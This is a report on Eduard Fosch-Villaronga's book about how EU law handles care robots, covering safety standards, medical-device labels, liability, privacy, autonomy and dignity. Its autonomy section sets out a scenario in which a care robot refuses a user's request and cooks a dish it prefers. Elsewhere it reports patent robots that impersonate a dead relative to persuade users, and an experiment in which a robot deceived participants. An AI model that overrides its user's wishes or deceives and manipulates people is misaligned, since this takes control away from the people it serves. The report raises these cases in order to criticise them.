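# Eduard Fosch-Villaronga's "Robots, Healthcare, and the Law" (2019)

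## What is the book, and which robots does it cover?

*Robots, Healthcare, and the Law: Regulating Automation in Personal Care* is a book by the legal scholar Eduard Fosch-Villaronga on how European law should treat robots that carry, support or keep company with people who need care. These robots work much closer to the human body than factory robots do, and some hold conversations. They therefore raise concerns not only about physical injury but also about privacy, the loss of human contact and cognitive safety, which means protecting a user's mind and emotions from harm by a robot. Fosch-Villaronga's central claim is that general legal principles are too abstract to guide the people who build such robots, and that a structured assessment of each robot's risks should supply that guidance.

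Routledge published Fosch-Villaronga's *Robots, Healthcare, and the Law* (2019) on 18 November 2019, with a copyright year of 2020. Fosch-Villaronga was then a Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral researcher at eLaw, Leiden University's centre for law and digital technologies, according to Universiteit Leiden's *New book release* (2019). He had joined eLaw that January, after research posts at the University of Twente and Queen Mary University of London.

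### From thesis to book

The book grew out of Fosch-Villaronga's doctoral thesis, *Towards a Legal and Ethical Framework for Personal Care Robots* (2017), which he wrote in a joint programme of five European universities. A library record for *Robots, healthcare, and the law* (2020) lists the book as a dissertation of one of the five, the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona. This report describes the book based on the publisher's summary and the table of contents, and takes the detail of the arguments from the thesis and Fosch-Villaronga's papers.

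The book and the thesis cover much the same material in a different order. The thesis takes one type of robot at a time. Its third chapter covers person carriers and physical assistants, and its fourth covers mobile servants. It discusses each type under the same eight headings: safety, consumer robotics, liability, user rights, autonomy, dignity, ethics and justice. Someone building an exoskeleton could therefore find all the relevant material in half of one chapter.

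The book covers robot types in a single chapter, the fourth. A chapter on the legal framework precedes five on legal issues: comprehensive safety; consumer robotics; responsibility, liability and accountability; privacy and data protection; and dignity and broader impacts. The assessment method, which closed the second chapter of the thesis, now has the third chapter to itself, plus an appendix on how to conduct an assessment. The new order helps a lawyer who wants to compare robots on a single issue, but the exoskeleton builder whose confusion prompted the project must now look for answers across five chapters.

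### What counts as a robot

The book's first chapter, "From forced labour to robots", takes its title from the Czech word *robota*, meaning forced or serf labour. Karel Čapek derived the name of the artificial workers in his 1920 play *R.U.R.* from the same word. Lawyers have no agreed modern definition of a robot, and in the thesis Fosch-Villaronga considers several. The technical standards describe a robot as an "actuated mechanism programmable in two or more axes" that has some autonomy, moves within its environment and performs intended tasks. The law professor Neil Richards and the roboticist William Smart proposed a looser definition, a constructed system that displays physical and mental agency but is not biologically alive. Fosch-Villaronga objects that such agency depends on the observer. He wants the law to rely on the robot's own characteristics and the setting in which people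 use it, regardless of the impression it makes on them.

At that stage he leaned towards a much longer definition, by the legal scholars Andrea Bertolini and Erica Palmerini, which includes programs without a physical body. He later chose a shorter, narrower one. His *Regulating Healthcare Robot and AI Technologies*, a policy paper that came out of a fellowship in Leuven in December 2019, defines a robot as a physical machine that can move and that carries out tasks automatically or with some autonomy. Under this scheme, a program that reads X-rays is artificial intelligence but not a robot.

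### Three types of personal care robot

The category in the book's subtitle, personal care, comes from ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, first published in 2014. The standard defines a personal care robot as a service robot that directly improves a person's quality of life, excluding medical uses. It also excludes robots that travel faster than 20 km/h, toys, industrial and military robots, and robots that fly or float. The standard does not define "personal care" itself. Fosch-Villaronga points out that in ordinary English the phrase means help with washing, dressing and eating, and that the robots the standard describes do not perform all of these functions.

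A person carrier transports someone to an intended destination. Toyota's i-Real, for example, carries a seated person on wheels. The committee behind the standard calls such machines "wheeled passenger carriers" and avoided the word "wheelchair" because wheelchairs are in principle medical devices and subject to other rules.

A physical assistant robot supports or adds to a person's abilities. Honda's walking assist device, released in 2015 for people with weakened leg muscles, acts on the wearer's thighs to control the stride. The standard separates assistants that restore normal ability from those that increase it beyond normal. It also separates robots that fasten to the body from those that don't. Exoskeletons, which are powered frames that help a wearer stand, walk or lift, fasten to the body.

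Mobile servant robots move around and do tasks for people, handling objects or exchanging information. Panasonic's HOSPI(R), an autonomous delivery robot, was certified under ISO 13482 in 2016. The thesis also puts socially assistive robots in this category, and they are why the category raises the hardest questions about emotion and deception. Fosch-Villaronga calls servant robots social because they do the task themselves and interact with the user largely through speech and other signals. He calls carriers and assistants non-social because they help the user do something and work through bodily contact. He also classes the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, as non-social because it does not interact socially with its owners, even though they name it and feel sorry for it.

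The types of robot are less distinct than their definitions suggest. The first robot to obtain the ISO certificate was Panasonic's Resyone, a bed that turns into a reclining wheelchair. The standard's committee treated it as a mobile servant, but Fosch-Villaronga excludes it from that type.

The book also goes beyond ISO 13482. The summary in Universiteit Leiden's announcement lists social therapy robots and physical assistants for rehabilitation alongside wheeled passenger carriers. The standard excludes medical uses, and therapy and rehabilitation are either borderline cases or medical uses, though the boundary is disputed.

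### Why principles are not enough

The argument starts with the engineers who build the robots. In 2014 Fosch-Villaronga attended a summer school on medical and service robots in Lausanne, where a speaker presented a 2012 Eurobarometer survey. According to the thesis, 60 percent of respondents (65 percent in a later passage) would ban robots from the care of children, elderly people and disabled people. Engineers were building such robots anyway, and they told him that they knew of no legislation or guidelines for them. The 2016 report of a European coordination project devoted two pages to healthcare robots.

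Fosch-Villaronga gives a builder who finds a legal obstacle three options: change the robot, ask regulators to change the law, or carry on and risk breaking it. Most, he writes, try first and ask for forgiveness later. He bases this mainly on conversations and laboratory visits in Lausanne, Asturias and the United States, without a survey of builders. But it fits the history, since before 2014 the rules for robots were written for industrial machines with hardly any human contact, and research centres went ahead with care robots anyway.

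ISO 13482 partly filled the gap, but it is voluntary and covers only safety. It does not address the unauthorised surveillance of patients, the misuse of their data or the jobs a robot may displace. Other private documents had appeared by the time of the book, including a British standard on the ethical design of robots and a set of design principles from the engineers' association IEEE (Fosch-Villaronga and Albo-Canals, 2019).

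In Fosch-Villaronga's view, lawmakers have the opposite problem, because they know the law but lack technical knowledge. Developers often see a practical answer that a lawyer would miss, and one of the thesis's examples is a small drone that flies a fixed program without GPS. So the two groups need each other's information but have no regular way to exchange it.

General principles do not provide that information either. "Respect privacy" is sound advice for the builders of exoskeletons, person carriers and mobile servants, but it does not specify what each should design differently, because these robots affect different kinds of privacy. Fosch-Villaronga uses a typology by the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops and colleagues, who divide privacy into eight basic types, all of which involve control over information about oneself. An exoskeleton affects bodily privacy because it is strapped to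 its wearer. A person carrier affects behavioural privacy, which concerns what people do in public view, and a mobile servant affects decisional privacy, which concerns intimate choices.

Fosch-Villaronga argues for assessing the legal and ethical risks of a particular robot in a particular setting. EU law already had a model for this in the privacy impact assessment, which the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data protection law, makes compulsory in some cases. But a privacy assessment finds only privacy risks, and the same robot can also injure its user, put a nurse out of work and leave it unclear who is to blame. He therefore proposes a single assessment for each technology that covers all its impacts, called the Robot Impact Assessment in the book and the Care Robot Impact Assessment in the thesis. Builders would use the results to comply with the law, and lawmakers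 would be told of any gaps in the law that the results reveal.

### The positions it argues against

The most substantial of these is RoboLaw, an EU-funded research project that began in 2012 and studied self-driving cars, surgical robots, prostheses and care robots. According to Fosch-Villaronga, RoboLaw's researchers held that a robot's technical qualities are not by themselves a reason to regulate it. They argued that even the ability to act autonomously and learn is not enough reason to view robots differently, since a robot remains a product that people use and has no rights of its own. In their view, technical details become relevant once society has decided to encourage or restrain a development.

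This approach is sensible because it lets society choose what to promote or forbid and avoids the need for new law with every new device. Fosch-Villaronga replies that RoboLaw did no field study, did not examine the separate types of robot in depth, and reached rather vague conclusions. He also cites Eurobarometer figures showing that many Europeans dislike the idea of care robots, but these support him less because they are not evidence about whether rules should follow technical features. His thesis still owes much to RoboLaw. Its eight headings regroup the project's themes, and he calls the project's work a starting point.

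Fosch-Villaronga objects to starting from existing bodies of law and applying them to robots. The clearest example he discusses is a 2012 green paper by another group of researchers, who treated driverless cars as a matter of motoring law and privacy in assistive robots as a matter of computer privacy. They rejected starting from individual robots because it might overlook legal issues, break the problem into fragments, miss what robots have in common, and take too long. Fosch-Villaronga answers that concrete cases show how a technology works, that fragments make it easier to identify the law involved, that nobody can know what robots share without examining them, and that lack of time should not override users' protection. The third answer is the weakest, because he himself observes that a drone and a care robot may threaten privacy in very similar ways, and a general privacy rule would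 cover both without anyone studying either. He presents the assessment as a combination of the two approaches.

In its 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose legislation. Fosch-Villaronga's footnotes cite the draft of May 2016, so his account reflects that text more than the final one. Parliament wanted a definition of "smart robots" based on traits such as autonomy and the capacity to learn. It based its ethical guidance on the principles of doing good, avoiding harm and respecting people's autonomy, and on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. It also called for specific rules on care robots because it was concerned that they could dehumanise care.

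Fosch-Villaronga objects that a law foreseeable in 10 to 15 years does not help someone designing a robot now and could be obsolete when it arrives. He thinks dehumanisation may come more from how people use a robot than from the robot itself. For example, a robot that helps autistic children socialise adds to human contact. His complaint about timing is reasonable from a designer's point of view but a little harsh on Parliament, which addressed its recommendations to the Commission and never meant them as a design manual.

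Some people think that robots need no law of their own. Lawyers call a field like "robot law" a "law of the horse", a phrase that the American judge Frank Easterbrook made famous in 1996 when he argued against a separate law of cyberspace. The argument is that sales law already covers the sale of a horse and tort law covers injuries from its kick, so anyone who groups the many cases about horses together will miss the principles that decide them.

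Fosch-Villaronga concedes much of this. In the Leuven policy paper, he describes a "mosaic" of existing EU rules on product safety, defective products, medical devices and data protection that may apply to a healthcare robot. He expects regulators to check whether these rules already address a problem before writing new ones. The thesis leaves lawmakers to decide, using the assessments' findings, whether care robots need a separate code. His argument requires only that builders cannot tell which parts of current general law apply to their robot.

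## Does EU law make care robots safe and settle who is liable?

EU product law treats a robot that helps someone stand or travel as either a medical device or some other product, usually a machine, and has no separate category for care robots. The maker's duties depend on the classification. Bessler, Prange-Lasonder and colleagues (2021) explain in *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* that makers of medical devices must support their clinical claims with clinical data and keep collecting safety evidence after the product reaches the market. Makers of other care robots follow the Machinery Directive of 2006 and can use ISO 13482 to show that they comply.

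CEN, a European standards body, adopted the voluntary standard without changes, and a robot that meets it gains a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume that the robot satisfies the directive on the points the standard covers. Fosch-Villaronga notes in his thesis that American law offers no such presumption.

### Care robot or medical device

Whether a robot is a medical device depends on its maker's intended purpose, as stated on the label, in the instructions and in advertising. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, medical purposes include treating a disability or compensating for one. ISO 13482 excludes medical devices but covers exoskeletons and wheeled carriers, which many people would use to treat or compensate for a disability.

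Similar machines are therefore classified differently. The Japanese company Cyberdyne sells its HAL exoskeleton in medical and non-medical versions. When Fosch-Villaronga wrote his thesis, sellers marketed PARO, a robotic seal used in therapy, as a medical device in the United States and as a non-medical product in Spain. He reports that some developers describe a robot's features separately from its use in order to avoid the medical rules. He would prefer to classify robots by their capabilities, setting and interaction with people. That would make the medical rules harder to avoid, but it would also make it harder for makers to know in advance which rules apply.

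Fosch-Villaronga expected the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 26 May 2021, to end the confusion. Under the regulation, a device with both a medical and a non-medical purpose must meet both sets of requirements. He took this to mean that both versions of an exoskeleton like HAL would fall under the medical rules. His reading goes further than the text, which concerns a single device with two purposes. A company that sells two products with different stated purposes can still keep the non-medical one outside the medical rules.

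Under the regulation, a medical robot that is also a machine must meet the machinery safety requirements wherever these are more specific than the medical ones. ISO 13482 still does not formally apply to medical robots, though Bessler and colleagues think developers can borrow some of the standard's methods. Rehabilitation robots have had their own safety standard since 2019.

Classification is also uncertain among non-medical robots. A hospital in Asturias uses driverless vehicles to deliver food, medicines and laundry. Gurvinder Virk, who chaired the ISO group on personal care robots, told Fosch-Villaronga that these were industrial robots, because they improve the hospital's processes and only indirectly the patients' lives. But Panasonic's HOSPI(R), which does nearly the same job, holds a personal care certificate. The personal care standard's speed limit of 20 km/h also complicates classification,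 since one Segway model reaches 24 km/h. The "i-Resyone", a carrier that Fosch-Villaronga invents to test his method, can travel at 30 km/h and would fall outside the standard.

### What Resyone's label decides

His main example is Resyone, Panasonic's certified bed. Its wheelchair section detaches so that one carer can move a person out of bed without lifting them. The bed could be classified in at least four ways, each with different safety requirements.

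| Label | Why it could fit | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile servant | The certifiers chose it | Hazards that the standard lists only for person carriers drop out |
| Person carrier | The chair takes a person from place to place | The maker must consider rollover and runaway as a passenger gets on or off |
| Physical assistant not fastened to the body | It helps a person move between bed and chair | The standard's specific hazards for assistants do not apply, as they concern fastened robots |
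| Medical device | Panasonic calls part of it a wheelchair | Medical device law applies and ISO 13482 formally does not |

The hazards omitted under the first label are serious for a wheelchair. Fosch-Villaronga cites a 1990 study of fatal wheelchair accidents in the United States, in which falls from the chair accounted for 77.4 percent of the deaths. He concludes that the certifiers did not take these hazards into account.

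However, he had not seen the certification file. The standard's hazard list is a recommended minimum, and an assessor could have considered tipping anyway under its general rules on stability. So the case shows that the label was a poor fit, but not that Resyone is unsafe.

For robots that change shape, he recommends assessing every state and every transition between states. For instance, a carrier that can become a bed might disable that function outdoors. Applying several standards to one robot would also cover the hazards, but he warns that this could over-regulate the robot.

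Later law has not created a category for such hybrids. The 2023 Machinery Regulation, which replaces the 2006 directive from 20 January 2027, keeps the same broad approach to machines. ISO has been revising its standard, a process that Fosch-Villaronga's later research was meant to inform, and the draft's title refers to "service robots" instead of "personal care robots". A wider scope should make a delivery robot like HOSPI(R) easier to classify, but the standard cannot change the boundary with medical devices, because legislation sets it.

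### Physical and cognitive safety

ISO 13482 sets design requirements for robots that touch people, whereas older standards relied largely on fences. It covers hazards such as batteries, sharp edges, vibration, posture, unexpected movement and wrong autonomous decisions. It mentions stress and badly designed controls, but Fosch-Villaronga finds almost no guidance in it on users' emotions. It leaves separate requirements for different groups of users, such as older people, to future editions.

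Fosch-Villaronga distinguishes certified safety from perceived safety, meaning how much danger a user senses and how comfortable the user feels. The two are hard to separate with an exoskeleton, because a wearer who is afraid of falling may tense up, control the device badly, and become more likely to fall. The designers of EXO-LEGS, a European exoskeleton, limited its assistance to 30 percent of the force needed so that the wearer could overpower it if it failed. He doubts that a tired or frightened wearer could always do so.

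His example for carriers is the protective stop, in which a robot that detects a fault stops and stays still. Engineers consider this safe, but a user stranded in front of a garage, unable to move the chair or phone for help, probably would not. He suggests training for users, possibly with a driving test, and a way for the robot to contact the care home.

In his Leuven policy paper, Fosch-Villaronga calls for protecting both physical and cognitive safety, and notes that nobody knows which safeguards apply at the social or psychological level. His argument is strongest for fear, which can lead directly to physical injury. Emotional attachment to a therapy robot is harder to treat as a safety defect, because some attachment may be part of the therapy.

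Later EU law partly addresses psychological harm. The Machinery Regulation requires makers to address the psychological stress that interacting with a machine may cause, although the 2006 directive already required them to minimise psychological stress on operators. The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied to consumer products since 13 December 2024, requires makers to consider vulnerable users and whether a product can learn. Its preamble also mentions risks to mental health from connected products. None of these laws sets a test or limit for fear, confusion or attachment, so developers still have little to measure a design against.

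### How well the hazard list fits exoskeletons

The standard's list also has weaknesses on physical hazards. Fosch-Villaronga points out that it treats collisions with walls and other obstacles as not applicable to exoskeletons, although some models are due to include navigation. It also treats travel instability as not applicable to physical assistants, although poor balance is a leading cause of falls among older people.

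*Relevance of hazards in exoskeleton applications* (Massardi, Pinto-Fernandez and colleagues, 2023), a later survey by other researchers, offers an indirect check. The team sent an anonymous questionnaire to the mailing lists of exoskeleton, biomechanics and robotics researchers. They received 65 answers: 46 from people in research, 15 from company engineers and four from physiotherapists. Most respondents worked with powered devices for the legs.

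The questionnaire listed seven hazards, which the researchers had merged from two standards (ISO 13482 and the one for medical rehabilitation robots), a list by the US Food and Drug Administration, and the scientific literature. Respondents used three-point scales to rate how often they had met each hazard and how severe the consequences were, and then chose likely causes.

The most frequent problem was misalignment between the robot's joints and the wearer's. Sixteen of 63 respondents, or 25 percent, experienced it at least once a day during use, while fewer than 10 percent reported any other hazard that often. Unintended or unexpected movement was most often rated severe, meaning that the user needed medical attention and had to stop. Twelve of 63 respondents, or 19 percent, gave it that rating, and 13 percent gave it to user error. When the researchers combined each respondent's frequency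 and severity ratings into one score, most scores for every hazard except misalignment fell in the lowest of three bands.

The fit with ISO 13482 is therefore mixed. The standard covers unintended movement directly, and a 2020 technical report adds a worked risk assessment for exoskeletons, in which five of the ten hazards concern unintended movement. Misalignment appears by name in the medical standard, but the clauses that Massardi and colleagues drew from ISO 13482 cover it only through general provisions on posture and physical contact. Vibration, which they included because ISO 13482 mentions it, was rare and mostly minor. A maker of a non-medical exoskeleton who worked only from ISO 13482 could give too little attention to misalignment, the problem users meet most.

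The survey does not support much more than that, because its respondents were mostly researchers who use exoskeletons under supervision, and they were rating many different devices. The researchers left out falls, reasoning that falls usually result from another hazard. They also did not ask about fear, so the results are not evidence for or against the case for cognitive safety. The results do support the call for training, because 68 percent of respondents named insufficient training as a cause of user error.

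### Private standards and public law

A more basic objection concerns who writes the hazard lists, and better lists would not answer it. *Robots, standards and the law* (Fosch-Villaronga and Golia, 2019) compares private standards with public legislation. It finds that standards are concrete enough for an engineer to apply, but they are voluntary and tend to reflect the interests of industry. Legislation has democratic authority and a broad protective scope, but it is often too abstract to apply to a particular machine.

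They also question how voluntary standards really are. A company that ignores one may lose access to a market or a public contract, or find that its products do not work with those of other companies. These losses can hurt more than a formal legal penalty. Governments also come to depend on standards, because adopting one costs less than writing their own rules.

Standards bodies consult widely, but companies usually hold the technical knowledge and can afford to attend meetings year after year. Consumer groups, human rights organisations and the governments of poorer countries often cannot afford to. As a result, on this account, bodies that no electorate controls make rules with nearly the force of law.

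In the thesis, Fosch-Villaronga also complains that readers have to pay for standards and that a standard does not set consequences for breaking it. Legislation can be enforced in court and limits a company's freedom to interpret its own obligations.

The complaint about industry control is somewhat too strong for ISO 13482. CEN's work on it followed a mandate from the European Commission and the European Free Trade Association, and the Machinery Directive, which is binding law, ranks above it. Public authorities therefore chose the goals and left the technical means to experts, which is reasonable. The complaint is stronger where the goals are vague, as with cognitive safety, because the experts then also decide what counts as safe enough. Fosch-Villaronga and Golia want to keep standards, make the process more legitimate, and have lawmakers use the technical knowledge that standards produce.

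The Machinery Regulation keeps this division of work. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice addressed part of the complaint about access. It held, in a case about toy safety, that an overriding public interest justified disclosing harmonised standards because they form part of EU law.

### Who answers for an injury

Wrong labels can also mislead buyers. A family that buys a "wheelchair" will assume that somebody has tested it as one, so Fosch-Villaronga argues that a company should not sell a robot certified as a "mobile servant" as a wheelchair. He also tried the American consumer safety agency's online guide for manufacturers. He entered a wheeled passenger carrier, answered questions about children's products, clothing, packaging and hazardous substances, and received a report with no guidance on that type of robot. His test is evidence about American guidance more than about EU law,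 but European builders had no equivalent tool for care robots.

Liability raises harder problems. In one scenario in the thesis, Anna, who lives in a nursing home, runs over a visiting child while riding a robotic carrier in the garden. The child's mother sues Anna. Anna blames the home, the home blames the robot because it was driving itself, and the maker replies that the warranty has expired.

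Two of these answers fail under existing law. A robot cannot owe damages because it is not a legal person, and the end of a warranty does not end product liability. Under the EU's 1985 directive, a maker is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was not negligent. It can avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time of sale did not allow anyone to discover the defect (the development risk defence).

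The maker's responsibility then depends on what it promised. If it sold the carrier for indoor use and warned against taking it outside, Fosch-Villaronga thinks it might not be liable when the carrier drives into an open manhole. A maker that advertises outdoor travel must equip the robot to detect such holes. It also could not easily rely on the development risk defence if detailed mapping for self-driving cars already existed.

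The institution's choices also affect safety. The Asturias hospital gave its delivery robots their own corridors and lifts, so they rarely encounter patients. The imaginary nursing home saves money by putting its carriers into an old building with few changes, which makes accidents more likely however well the maker designed the carriers.

Fosch-Villaronga objects to the European Parliament's 2016 draft resolution, which favoured strict liability for robot makers whatever the type of robot, because the user may share control of the robot. The final 2017 resolution left the Commission to choose between strict liability and an approach based on who could best manage the risk.

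Control is even harder to divide with exoskeletons. Kapeller, Felzmann and colleagues (2020), a group that includes Fosch-Villaronga, consulted engineers, lawyers, philosophers and medical professionals for *A Taxonomy of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications of Wearable Robots*. They note that wearers adapt their intended movements to what the robot can do, while the robot responds to the wearer's body. Outside computer systems may also alter how the robot works. They quote the question "Am I walking in the suit, or is the suit walking me?" After a fall, a court would have to separate the wearer's contribution from the robot's, even though the device is designed to blend them.

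Some injuries also appear late. In another scenario from the thesis, a man trains with an exoskeleton at a gym and develops leg pain after he stops. His doctor suspects that the device activated his muscles abnormally, but the man felt well while using it and has no proof. Fosch-Villaronga adds that certifiers bear no responsibility for a robot's faults after issuing a certificate, so if they classified the robot wrongly, the injured person has nobody else to pursue.

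### Robots that learn

A robot that learns from experience may behave in ways that nobody programmed. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called the result a "responsibility gap", because it seems unfair to blame a maker for what a machine does after it changes its own rules during operation. The 1985 directive has a related weakness. A maker can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale, and this exemption might cover behavior the robot learned in a user's home.

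Some scholars would respond by giving robots a form of legal personality, an idea the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider. Fosch-Villaronga opposes it. In the thesis he draws on the philosopher Deborah Johnson, who argues that the gap depends on whether people choose to build machines they cannot control and whether other people accept them. When an algorithm does harm, the public still asks who is to blame and expects someone to prevent it from happening again.

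In the Leuven paper, Fosch-Villaronga states that a system's complexity is no reason to remove human responsibility. To explain the interest in blaming robots, he cites experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people who saw fewer and fewer blue dots began to call purple dots blue. He suggests that lawyers may be widening their concepts in a similar way. This is speculative, since judging the colour of dots is very different from legal theory. His practical argument is better. Engineers often cannot trace why a robot acted as it did, so he recommends recorders like the black boxes in aircraft, which would help a court find the responsible person.

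The new Product Liability Directive largely adopts his position. Member states must bring it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that go on sale after that date, while the 1985 rules still apply to older robots. It treats software as a product and includes a robot's ability to keep learning among the factors for deciding whether it is defective. According to its preamble, a maker who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm. The maker also remains responsible for defects caused by software updates under its control.

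The directive also eases the burden of proof. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and it can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The man with the damaged muscles would have a better chance under these rules. The final deadline for a claim rises from 10 years to 25 if an injury is slow to appear. Compensation extends to medically recognised psychological harm, which gives cognitive safety some legal protection, but only after the harm has occurred. The development risk defence is still available in most cases, but it now takes account of what could be known for as long as the maker controls the product.

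The directive does not settle how much a nursing home or a user should pay for careless use. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made negligence easier to prove in claims involving AI, including claims against organisations that use it. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. If Anna's nursing home chose an unsuitable building or failed to train her, the mother's claim against it would still depend on national negligence law, which differs between member states.

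## What does the book find missing on privacy, autonomy and dignity?

Safety and liability law deals mostly with injuries. But a robot can also share its user's private information, make choices for them or leave them with less human company, often without injuring anybody. Therapy robots raise all three problems because they work through conversation and emotion, often with children or people who have dementia.

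### What therapy robots do

*“I’ll take care of you,” said the robot* (Fosch-Villaronga and Albo-Canals, 2019) describes three roles for a social robot in therapy. A companion builds an emotional bond with a child. A playful tool has no autonomous control system and keeps the child absorbed while the therapist works. A coach tries to bring out a particular behaviour. In one project the paper describes, children with brain injuries took a robot home to do their exercises, and the researchers planned to compare them with children who had no robot. In another, at Tufts University, robots that relied on remote computers helped autistic children work together on LEGO engineering.

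Many qualitative studies support robot therapy for autistic children, but few quantitative studies test whether it works. Robots seem to suit these children partly because they are predictable and less intimidating than people. However, designers who want a lasting attachment may give a robot a personality by letting it sometimes disobey its own rules, which makes it less predictable and can weaken the therapy.

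It is also uncertain whether therapy robots count as medical devices. Makers may prefer to call them toys because toys can reach the market faster, but public health systems or insurers may pay for a medical device. Professional standards don't resolve the uncertainty either. According to Fosch-Villaronga and Albo-Canals, the North American body for standardising nursing diagnoses recognises therapy with animals, but not with robot pets, as a nursing intervention.

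### Privacy beyond personal data

The thesis links exoskeletons to bodily privacy, person carriers to behavioural privacy and mobile servants to decisional privacy, which reflects the data each robot needs. An exoskeleton measures its wearer's body and gait, and the wearer may later want to transfer those measurements to a new device. A carrier records where its passenger goes and when, which reveals habits and appointments. A servant robot in a smart home may use conversations, facial expressions, emails, card payments and browsing history, which reveal intimate choices and allow the robot to influence them.

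This classification helps a designer decide what to look at first, but it separates the categories too sharply. A carrier's cameras can also film passers-by, and Fosch-Villaronga himself expects servant robots to affect many kinds of privacy.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already covers much of this. It requires a legal basis for using personal data, limits collection to what is necessary for the purpose, and lets people see, move and erase their data. Fosch-Villaronga thinks the GDPR's exemption for household activities would not apply to servant robots, because their data also go to manufacturers and doctors.

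His main example of poor protection is Hello Barbie, a talking doll from the toy company Mattel. A separate company, ToyTalk, handled the speech recognition. Under its privacy policy, ToyTalk could not give Mattel the recordings but could share some transcripts. Other companies could use transcripts and extracted data for their own research, as long as the material no longer contained a child's voice. Children who confide in the doll are unlikely to know about these terms or ToyTalk's role.

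Fosch-Villaronga and Albo-Canals object that the doll's terms disclaimed responsibility for the compliance of the speech company, ToyTalk, with data protection law. They point out that under the GDPR a company may hire only data processors that offer sufficient guarantees. Their objection holds if ToyTalk was working on Mattel's behalf. If ToyTalk decided for itself how to use the data, it had its own duties under the regulation. Either way, the problem is more one of compliance and awareness than a gap in the law.

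Emotional data are a better example of a gap, because the GDPR gives health data special protection but does not list emotions. The regulation also requires companies to collect as little data as possible, but a robot that adapts to a child's moods needs a running record of the child's reactions. Consent is difficult too, because a robot may learn new functions after the user has agreed to the old ones, and a person with dementia may not understand the request. Fosch-Villaronga suggests "dynamic consent", which users would renew as the robot changes, but he found no research on how it would work for personal care robots.

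Fosch-Villaronga also points out that a protective stop halts a robot's movements, but no equivalent stops it from collecting data. He adds that the GDPR does not protect the data of dead people, and a 2015 Google patent describes a robot that could take on the personality of "a deceased loved one". He would require the consent of the person's heirs.

Data protection law does not apply when a robot intrudes without processing personal data, for example by rolling into a bathroom while someone is using it.

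The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, partly closes the gap on emotions. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned AI systems that infer emotions from people's faces, voices or other biometric data in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition in other settings have had to inform the people exposed to it, but parents who use a robot at home have no such duty.

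The exception raises the problem of labels again, because a school may be able to use a robot that reads pupils' faces if the robot is meant for therapy, but not if its maker sells the same machine as a classroom toy. The Act also classes emotion recognition as high-risk, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for such systems until as late as December 2027.

### Autonomy and delegation

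Fosch-Villaronga separates independence, which means doing things for oneself, from autonomy, which means deciding for oneself. Person carriers and exoskeletons support independence. The user of a mobile servant robot becomes less independent but can remain autonomous by giving the orders. He also cites the RoboLaw project's view that autonomy should be redefined as the ability to manage one's own forms of dependence, rather than a lack of dependence on others. By that definition, a person who delegates the housework to a robot loses no autonomy.

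Problems arise when the robot does not follow the order. In a scenario from the thesis, John asks his robot to heat up some leftovers. The robot says they are bad for his health and instead cooks a vegetable dish in peanut oil. John is allergic to peanuts, and his throat begins to close. The robot detects his racing heart and responds by suggesting a pill to relax him and playing soft jazz.

The scenario adapts an example in Google's patent, in which a robot learns about a user's allergy after the user has a reaction and scolds the robot. The patent also describes a robot that responds to disapproval by trying other tasks until it gets approval. Fosch-Villaronga objects that a robot must not try one nut after another on the user until it discovers that the user is allergic to all of them.

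The story combines two different wrongs. Cooking with peanut oil is a safety failure, and would be one even if John had asked for the dish. Refusing to heat the leftovers overrides his wishes, but human carers do this too, sometimes for good reasons. To compare the robot fairly with a carer, we would need to know whether John can argue with it, overrule it or complain to somebody, as he could with a carer.

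Medication is a harder case. One research robot brings a patient a pill and a glass of water. If wearable sensors show that the patient has not taken the pill, the robot could call a doctor or a relative. That might save the patient's life, but it also takes away their freedom to refuse treatment in private. The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means, but only if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. A decision to call the doctor might have such effects, but a decision to change dinner almost certainly would not. Fosch-Villaronga proposes "autonomy by design" as a principle for builders but doesn't work out what it would require of them.

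With therapy robots, other people may also choose the goal. Fosch-Villaronga and Albo-Canals ask who decided that autistic children must train in social skills, and why the rest of society does not make the same effort to understand them. A robot could follow every instruction from the therapist and still serve a purpose that the child never chose. This is a reason to involve autistic people in deciding what the robot is for, but not to regulate the robot differently, because the same objection applies equally to therapy without robots.

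Feeding robots are the best example of why human care is not always better. Some people with a spinal injury, Parkinson's disease or the effects of a stroke cannot feed themselves. Being fed by someone else is slow, requires both people to coordinate every mouthful, and often spoils the meal. Many adults also find it embarrassing. A robotic arm on a table or wheelchair lets them eat alone or with friends, without a carer holding the spoon. Some engineers who develop these arms say the devices give people more privacy and intimacy at mealtimes.

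The example shows that less human help can mean more autonomy when the person is able to choose. It does not establish that a care home could safely leave its residents alone at meals, since a carer's help with lunch may be some residents' longest conversation of the day. The benefit also depends on safety work, and Fosch-Villaronga asks for guidelines on which cutlery and movements a feeding arm may use.

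Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, and those that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

A robot that used an old man's loneliness to sell him things he could not afford might break the second ban. The bans would probably not cover most of the thesis's examples. Google's patent describes a robot that adopts the persona of the user's mother to say it is time to clean out the refrigerator, which is manipulative but does no significant harm. According to the Act's preamble, the bans also should not affect lawful medical treatment, including psychological treatment and physical rehabilitation. Therapists can therefore still use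 persuasive robots if they follow medical standards such as obtaining consent.

### Deception, childishness and lost company

Fosch-Villaronga worries about deception because users come to care about a robot that only acts as if it cares about them. In one therapy project, a girl cried when the researchers took the robot away. After Sony stopped making its robot dog Aibo, owners searched for people who could repair theirs, although they knew it was a machine. Fosch-Villaronga fears that such bonds make people easier to manipulate. He cites an experiment in which a robot deceived participants by exploiting their belief in its superior abilities.

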